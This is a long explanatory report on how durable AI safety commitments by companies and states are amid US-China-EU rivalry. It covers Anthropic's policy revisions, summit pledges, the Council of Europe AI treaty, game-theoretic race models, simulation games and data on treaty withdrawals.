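# How Durable Are AI Safety Commitments When Great Powers Compete and Write Their Own Rules?

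## What has been promised, by whom, and how a promise can fail

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a state to take or avoid some action to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Companies and governments have made many since 2023. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the risks they address range from catastrophic misuse to models that do not follow human intent.

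Most of these promises rested on the assumption that states would cooperate. The United States, China and the European Union now compete over AI, and each writes its own rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the first report of a UN scientific panel, which put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. The EU has much less computing power, but it has the most comprehensive AI law.

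Two terms help in judging how such rivalry affects a promise. Durability is the extent to which a commitment's content stays intact and its maker keeps acting on it after political or competitive conditions change. Exposure is how easily a change in relations between states, or in one government's policy, can undo the commitment.

### The kinds of commitment

Developers make the most detailed promises, in published policies called safety frameworks. A framework states which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety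 procedures could not keep up. Anthropic can change the policy at any time without anyone else's agreement. Its page of current and prior versions lists four that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026.

Companies also make pledges to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing their risk and safety protocols. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes the commitments as voluntary and nonbinding, so a signatory can stop honouring them at once, with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. Governments made each other a similar promise in the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023. The declaration acknowledged the dangers of frontier AI but created no enforceable duties, so any government that signed it could drop it at any time without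 telling anyone.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, also make agreements with one another and with developers. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Participation is formally voluntary, and in practice either side could end the arrangement within days if the developer stopped submitting models or CAISI stopped testing them.

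Understandings between two states are looser than the word "agreement" suggests. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). That declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Sometimes each government issues its own text. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November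 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Either leader could end such an understanding alone by sending nobody to the next meeting.

Treaties are supposed to be harder to leave. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 35, any party may leave at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so if notice arrived on 10 January, the party would leave on 1 May.

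Nobody has yet needed the withdrawal clause, because the treaty is not in force, and a signatory that never ratifies will not need it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

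Domestic law ranges from fragile to fairly solid. An American president can cancel an executive order or a presidential memorandum with one signature, as President Donald Trump did on 5 June 2026 with a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. A statute takes longer to change. Amending the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires agreement between the European Parliament and the governments of the member states. In the summer of 2026 they agreed on an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which deferred the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

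The last type of commitment is the technical standard, a document agreed in a standards body that specifies how to build, test or manage a product or process. The main international venue for AI standards is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members decide together and slowly, so no state can cancel a standard alone. But a standard binds only those who adopt it or whose law or contracts require it, and a state can cancel its effect at home as quickly as it can change the law that requires it.

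A promise's legal form is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it binds anyone today. The treaty looks like the firmest of these instruments, but for now no state has to carry it out, while the AI Act already imposes duties even though no foreign government agreed to it.

### Five ways to fail

Commentators write that a company or a government has "dropped" or "broken" a promise, and those verbs cover quite different events.

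The plainest way for a promise to fail is formal withdrawal, when the maker announces that the promise no longer binds it. Trump's cancellation of the Biden memorandum is one example, and a notice under Article 35 would be another. Such withdrawals are public and can be dated.

A promise can fail through rewriting, when the document keeps its name but its content changes. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first versions of Anthropic's policy set out levels of capability with matching safeguards for each. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced that trigger with what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls more flexible responses. It also has chapters on regular risk reports and outside review of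 them. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as reinforcing what had worked and adding transparency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Both can be right. Durability concerns the content of a particular promise, so the pause commitment failed even if the new policy is better overall.

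A promise can also lapse without being cancelled if nobody renews it. In November 2023 Biden and Xi announced that their governments would discuss the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to talk about export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Some promises have an end date from the start. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

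Non-performance, in which the maker still endorses a promise but does not keep it, is harder to spot than withdrawal or rewriting. A company that signed at Seoul and never published a safety protocol would have broken its promise without withdrawing it or changing the text. An outsider would have to look for the missing document, and many promises concern conduct that leaves no document.

The last way a promise can fail is displacement, in which another rule takes over what the promise covered. This may be starting to happen to CAISI's testing agreements. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead and gives CAISI's parent agency a consultative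 role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. If developers come to treat the new scheme as the one that matters, the older agreements could remain formally in force but be little used.

### Five questions that measure exposure

The same five questions can be put to any commitment, whatever its form:

1. Can one actor cancel it?
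2. Does it depend on a rival's conduct?
3. Does it slow the development of capability, or only add information?
4. Can others see a breach?
5. Does a court or a regulator enforce it?

Sorting by legal form mostly answers the first question. The second identifies conditional commitments, which bind only if others, such as rival firms or states, act in the same way. In a company framework, the condition is usually a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival, possibly in another country, proceeds without a comparable one. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) discusses such a provision in Anthropic's proposals. Mengesha grants that it is conditional and transparent, as he thinks a good mechanism should be, but still counts it as a relaxation of commitments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts commitments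 related to competitors in a separate appendix.

Governments sometimes deny that their AI commitments are linked to competition. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, gives only the American account. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The understanding therefore coexisted with sharp competition for a week, which is too short to prove Bessent right.

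The third question is what a company gives up by keeping its promise. A company that pauses training loses ground to its rivals, while one that publishes a risk report loses only some staff time. The first kind of promise is likely to be dropped sooner, and Anthropic's rewrite fits that pattern, since it removed the commitment to pause and added the reports. According to Semafor, an executive gave the reason that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A promise that requires no sacrifice has a different weakness. Mengesha uses the economists' term "cheap talk" for announcing commitments that their makers lose nothing by announcing and are unlikely to honour.

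On the fourth question, much depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping its promise. Anyone can check whether a company has published a protocol, but outsiders may never learn whether a human really decided on a military strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. It is therefore unclear what would count as a breach.

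The AI Act differs from nearly everything else described so far because regulators and courts enforce it. The Council of Europe treaty has no court of its own to settle disputes between its parties. Article 29 leaves these disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, and Article 26 requires each party to set up its own body to oversee compliance. Csernatoni calls the treaty legally enforceable but also finds that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement. The second description fits the treaty's text better.

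The answers do not measure how good a promise is. A promise to exchange views once a year depends little on a rival's restraint, slows nobody down, and could last for decades while changing very little. Low exposure is valuable only if keeping the promise would reduce some risk.

### Rules that one state makes alone

Unilateral rule-making means a state sets rules for AI through its own laws, orders or trade measures, without the agreement of the other states affected. The EU does this through the AI Act, China through binding measures on labelling AI-generated content, and the United States through export controls on chips.

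A government acting alone sometimes retreats from safety, but it can also make a rule stricter than the promise it replaces. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the AI Act and for two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In those places, the law now requires part of what a developer could once abandon by editing its website, and no foreign government had to consent. Lawmakers can also loosen such rules on their own, as the EU did with its 16-month deferral. Executive Order 14409 falls somewhere in between. Under it, the government asks developers for early access to their models, but the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

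Export controls are harder to classify. Bessent argued in November 2026 that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and on that view limiting chip sales is a safety measure. Chinese officials in Geneva had treated the same controls as an attempt to hamper their country's development. A measure that one side considers necessary for safety may therefore leave the other unwilling to make further promises. China has meanwhile begun to build its own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

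### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the pause commitment.
- November 2023: Governments issue the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi announce talks on AI risks.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold the only meeting of those talks; sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty; the United States and the EU sign.
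- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- July 2025: China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic's version 3.0 removes the pause commitment.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 and replaces the Biden-era national security memorandum.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Act's transparency rules take effect, while its high-risk obligations wait another 16 months.
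- September to November 2026: Washington and Beijing agree on an AI incident channel and then, by the American account, on human involvement in military AI decisions.

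## What models and simulations of an AI race predict

A conditional commitment binds only while rivals keep theirs, so its durability depends on what each side expects the other to do. Researchers usually study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Some have also put people into simulated AI races to see how they behave. None of this work measures how real states behave, but it identifies which facts would make a promise between rivals stable, so people can argue about those facts with evidence.

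### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back, for example by not training a more powerful model, and racing. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 2 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had held back. A promise to hold back makes no difference here unless something else changes the payoffs.

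In a stag hunt, which some authors call a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is the best outcome for everyone. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The numbers in this table come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

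A should hold back if B does, since it then gets 10 instead of 2, and race if B races, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, and which one the players reach depends on trust. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, A gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing, so it should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above one half.

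Whether verification can prevent an AI race depends on which payoff table describes the situation. In a stag hunt, verification only has to make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman point out that the more both sides dread a race, the less confidence they need. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, A races even if it is certain that B is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is a stag hunt. They start from the premises of people who want America to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this. A rival would then have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. The state that built the system would also be in danger, because it could lose control of something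 able to defeat a superpower, or the people who controlled it could overpower their own government. A rational state should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

Such a state might still race out of fear. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system.

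This argument holds only if governments see the dangers this way, and they may not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, each implying different payoffs. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect the first state with superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else. This makes winning worth more than mutual restraint and gives the race the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control whoever wins, so no state gains by winning. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but doesn't give any state the power to defeat all others. A government that believed this would see little reason to pause or to race desperately.

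Washington and Beijing may hold different doctrines. If one government has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of a stag hunt, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, seeing this, races too. Restraint requires both governments to fear the race and to believe that the other does too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, which would make secret racing less tempting. But even if the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, that conclusion applies only to agreements not to build superintelligence, and few of the commitments made since 2023 are of that kind. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic only about such agreements. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to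 tell apart.

### Races without an agreement

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without safety commitments. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

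A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, where μ reflects how much capability matters in the race. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster likelier by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n for n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. This probability rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as μ rises because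 capability then matters more relative to skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
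| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger here because teams react to it. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, so it cuts precautions when the second team is close behind. The ranking of the two lower rows can reverse when enmity and μ are both low, but total ignorance is always the safest case.

The effect of extra teams also reverses in some cases. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors makes the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

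Teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are, but they make no promises that anyone could verify, so the result about knowledge is not direct evidence against verification. In practice, though, an inspector may learn about capability and compliance at once. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes secrets that matter for security.

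*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the gap between rivals changes over time. Two states start with different levels of knowledge about a risky technology, and each may move up a level by chance in any period. In each period, a state either waits or deploys. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hit both states. Each state gets 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, with e between 0 and 1, so it would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

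In this model, a neck-and-neck race is often the most dangerous kind. The exception is when enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a decent chance of winning with what it has. That state gambles on technology it does not understand, and if it catches up it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A state that is hopelessly behind does not gamble.

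This matters for export controls, which American officials defend as a way to keep China behind. In the model, a gap reduces risk if it is wide enough to make the weaker side give up, but can increase risk if it leaves that side frustrated but capable. The model cannot be used to determine which case applies to China. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggest reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, whereas the effect of most other factors depends on circumstances.

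Progress on safety can make a disaster more likely if it leads states to use the technology sooner. With enmity at 0.3, if each use of the most capable version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses that version until someone has mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. A technical advance that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, although further advances would reduce the danger again. The draft is marked as preliminary and concentrates on the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse.

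*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes something resembling a prisoner's dilemma among companies rather than states, in which each company finds it rational to deploy AI systems that nobody has properly checked. The systems' alignment with what people intend can then decay unless institutions keep strengthening oversight.

Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but checking the result still takes human time, which does not get cheaper. Whoever deploys unchecked systems keeps the gains but shares the harm with everyone else. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules, among other measures, so that careful developers do not lose to reckless ones. Such rules could work within one country, but it is harder to see how they would restrain a foreign rival they do not reach. The prisoner's dilemma is hardest to escape between such rivals.

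### When an agreement holds

Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation, because a state that cheats may lose the other side's cooperation later. This deterrent is stronger when the other side would notice cheating quickly and both expect the relationship to last.

Take mutual racing as the zero point. In each round of mutual restraint, each state gains 2. A state that races in secret gains 4 a round until its rival detects it after k rounds. From then on both race and gain 0. Each state also cares less about later rounds than about the present one, and there is some chance that relations collapse first, in which case both race and again gain 0. Let d be the discount factor (the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one) multiplied by the chance that relations survive the round. The two strategies are then worth:

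- Restraint: 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)
- Secret racing: 4 + 4d + … + 4dᵏ⁻¹ = 4(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d)

Restraint is at least as good if 2 ≥ 4(1 − dᵏ), which simplifies to dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.9, perfectly stable relations and detection after four rounds, dᵏ is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the agreement holds. If there is also a 10% chance in each round that relations collapse, perhaps over a trade dispute or a military incident, d drops to 0.81 and dᵏ to 0.430, so the agreement fails. The terms and the technology are the same, but neither state expects the agreement to last long enough to be worth keeping. The risk of a dispute over something else can therefore undo an AI agreement before any dispute occurs.

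Faster detection can compensate. If the rival notices after three rounds, the figure is 0.531 and restraint holds again. The table gives the slowest detection at which it does so, still with a discount factor of 0.9:

| Chance per round that relations collapse | Value of d | Slowest detection that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 6 rounds |
| 5% | 0.855 | 4 rounds |
| 10% | 0.810 | 3 rounds |
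| 20% | 0.720 | 2 rounds |
| 30% | 0.630 | 1 round |
| 50% | 0.450 | None |

The payoff from cheating also matters. If secret racing yielded 8 a round, dᵏ would have to be at least 0.75, and even with perfectly stable relations the rival would need to notice within two rounds. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every case. All these numbers are invented for illustration, but whatever their values, worse relations or a larger payoff from cheating would require faster detection.

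Experts disagree about how quickly a state would notice secret AI development. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI development inside commercial clouds, unlike nuclear weapons development, is extraordinarily difficult to monitor and respond to. Both could be right about different promises, because satellite images can show a new data centre but not whether the company inside is skipping a safety test.

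Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on devices that would let AI chips prove how their owners use them, put detection and catastrophe into a single condition. They set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. An agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race compared with mutual restraint, P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins. If the rival detects the defection quickly, it can respond almost at once, so P(W | D) stays near 0.5.

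In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The 10% figure is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, the agreement holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep it below that.

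If winning is worth 2, the limit on the defector's odds of winning drops to 0.56, and it takes a one-in-three chance of catastrophe to bring it back to 0.75. Aarne and Petrie also write that restraint is stable whatever the defector's odds if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). For a prize worth 4, that means a 75% chance of catastrophe rather than 25%. States that value victory highly would therefore have to fear catastrophe much more than the paper suggests before they held back.

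A state that is far ahead may not want an agreement. With the values in the main example, a leader that expected to win 80% of the time would refuse to join. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20%, it would accept, because the highest chance of winning at which it would still join would then be 83%. The weaker side could also offer concessions that make restraint worth more to the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader instead makes concessions, sharing other discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but only under some conditions.

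Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war or the loss of control to AI. States would probably rather be conquered than destroyed, which makes cheating more attractive than the model implies, particularly when catastrophe looks unlikely.

In the models described so far, the payoffs stay the same from round to round. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that in AI they would change. During a pause, both sides stop advancing their AI models but computing power keeps growing, so a state that cheats in the second year can move faster than one that cheats in the first month. As the pause continues, the other side has less time to respond, and preventing a secret advance takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating.

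Gan's main example has a leader and a follower six months behind, with computing power that doubles every six months. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. It has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. That time would shrink as a pause continued. In month 18.9 it would fall below 6.89 months, the minimum needed to support the agreement to pause, and after 24 months it would be only 5.74 months.

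Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. At the original monitoring cost, the limit moves to month 25.5 if both sides also carry out matched safety research that each can verify. Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause between the United States and China. Neither improvement alone brings the limit close to the five years that Plan A proposes.

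These dates are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the payoffs and borrows from the AI Futures Project a scenario in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. More generally, the logic implies that a pause can become less durable even if relations between the two governments do not change.

Gan also found that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that preventing it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement is therefore harder to keep between close rivals. Stafford and colleagues found that a race can be safer when rivals are close, but they studied a race without an agreement.

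In the same model, if the leading country caps its monthly risk while the follower keeps racing, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls but the global chance rises, because the follower can catch up at a late and dangerous stage. This result depends on the form of the rule and on the assumption that the follower does not slow down in response.

### People in simulated races

Unlike the players in a mathematical model, officials do not calculate perfectly. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the next decade or so of AI, replaces those players with people. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

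In the standard version, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Every turn, each team devises up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and they may keep some decisions secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, sometimes with dice. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

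Agreements to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. Hasty agreements near the end of a game often broke down into cyberattacks or military conflict. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

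Players running companies also abandoned their principles. They spent much of the game persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

American elections also disrupted commitments. When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the United States usually broke with earlier policy, and other teams could no longer rely on existing agreements. Relations collapsed as in the worked example, but the cause was domestic. Some safety policies faded without such a break, as governments that had acted firmly early on turned to other goals.

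These games have several limits as evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and wrote the paper with one other researcher. They filled in a standard written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and relied on memory and reports to clients for the rest. Players came largely from circles already worried about AI risk. Most were American or European, and the facilitators doubt that players' confident portrayals of Chinese leaders were accurate. The paper does not report how many agreements players made or broke, so readers cannot calculate a defection rate.

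The game's structure may also encourage betrayal, because a session has to end and a team that cheats on the last turn loses no future cooperation. In the worked example, this is equivalent to setting d close to zero, where restraint fails no matter how good the inspectors are. Real governments seldom know which round is the last, but they might behave similarly if they believed that whoever built superintelligence first would end the contest.

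The players' refusal to delay deployment of a fictional system is harder to dismiss, because they knew about the risks, many had a professional interest in the subject, and they had nothing material at stake. It is therefore hard to be confident that a company with investors and a foreign rival would pause a real system.

Laboratory experiments are less realistic but give researchers more control. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the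 group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan to switch to Unsafe in the last one.

The data did not support the study's preregistered hypotheses. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, also did not predict their choices.

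In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical models, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 to 90% in the baseline case. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

Falling behind also seemed to make people more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. The main effect of race position was barely significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also varied with what the player did in the previous round.

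Players' choices depended on their opponent's last move. This fits a stag hunt better than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which the opponent's behaviour should not affect a player's choice. It also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players reward and punish each other. Both explanations suggest that one visible breach of a safety commitment could lead to others.

To interpret participants' choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which four simple strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs. When the model assumed that success strongly drives imitation, the winning strategy was always to play Unsafe at low risk, to start Unsafe and then respond to the opponent at medium risk, and to start Safe and then respond at high risk. But the version that best matched participants' choices included a great deal of random behaviour, so the theory explains those choices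 only loosely.

The experiment is limited as evidence about states because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while the catastrophes in the race models hurt everyone. Someone who ignores a 90% risk to themselves might be more careful, or even less careful, if an opponent would suffer too.

### Is there a race at all?

Every model and game so far starts with its players already in a race. Critics argue that the race between the United States and China is partly a story that companies and politicians tell because it brings in money and discourages regulation. If so, the models describe a situation that people created partly by talking as if it already existed.

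In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman observed that American politics mainly aimed to keep a general technological lead over China, and that calls for a dedicated race to superintelligence had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. A country can want better technology than its rival without believing that whoever finishes first will rule the world. Such a country would lose some sales and prestige from a year's delay, but one that did believe this would fear losing everything, and no safety commitment is likely to survive that belief.

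But a false story can still start a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* warns that merely believing an adversary is close to a breakthrough could destabilise relations, because rivals would act on rumours. In the stag hunt with the payoffs above, A holds back as long as it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that B will hold back too. If a rumour lowers A's estimate from 30% to 5%, A races. B sees this and races too, which gives both governments evidence that the rumour was true.

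The sceptics can accept that AI could bring lasting power. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, as finding it plausible that a leading state could at some point make its advantage permanent. The two sides disagree about whether governments are now competing for a permanent advantage, and whether saying so makes them more likely to compete.

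The models also treat each state as a single actor with fixed preferences. But in *Intelligence Rising*, American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, and elections changed what the government wanted. Most of the models have only two players, which leaves little room for the EU. The outcome depends on how much a government values winning, how likely it thinks catastrophe is, and how long it expects a rival to keep its word, all of which must be estimated outside the models.

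## What happened to earlier treaties when rivalry grew

States have joined and left treaties for more than a century, and scholars have counted the withdrawals and studied the best-known cases. This record offers evidence of how long a rival will keep its word, which a payoff table cannot show.

### How often states leave

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. About 60% had one, according to Helfer in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. This is consistent with Finke (2026), who uses notice periods for 86 agreements from the same study in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Nearly all the human rights treaties had a withdrawal clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The most common notice periods were 12 and six months. Finke puts four months'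 notice at the 28th percentile, so the three months in the Council of Europe's AI treaty is relatively short. Most of the sampled agreements had only two parties, and Helfer suspects that withdrawal clauses are more common in larger treaties.

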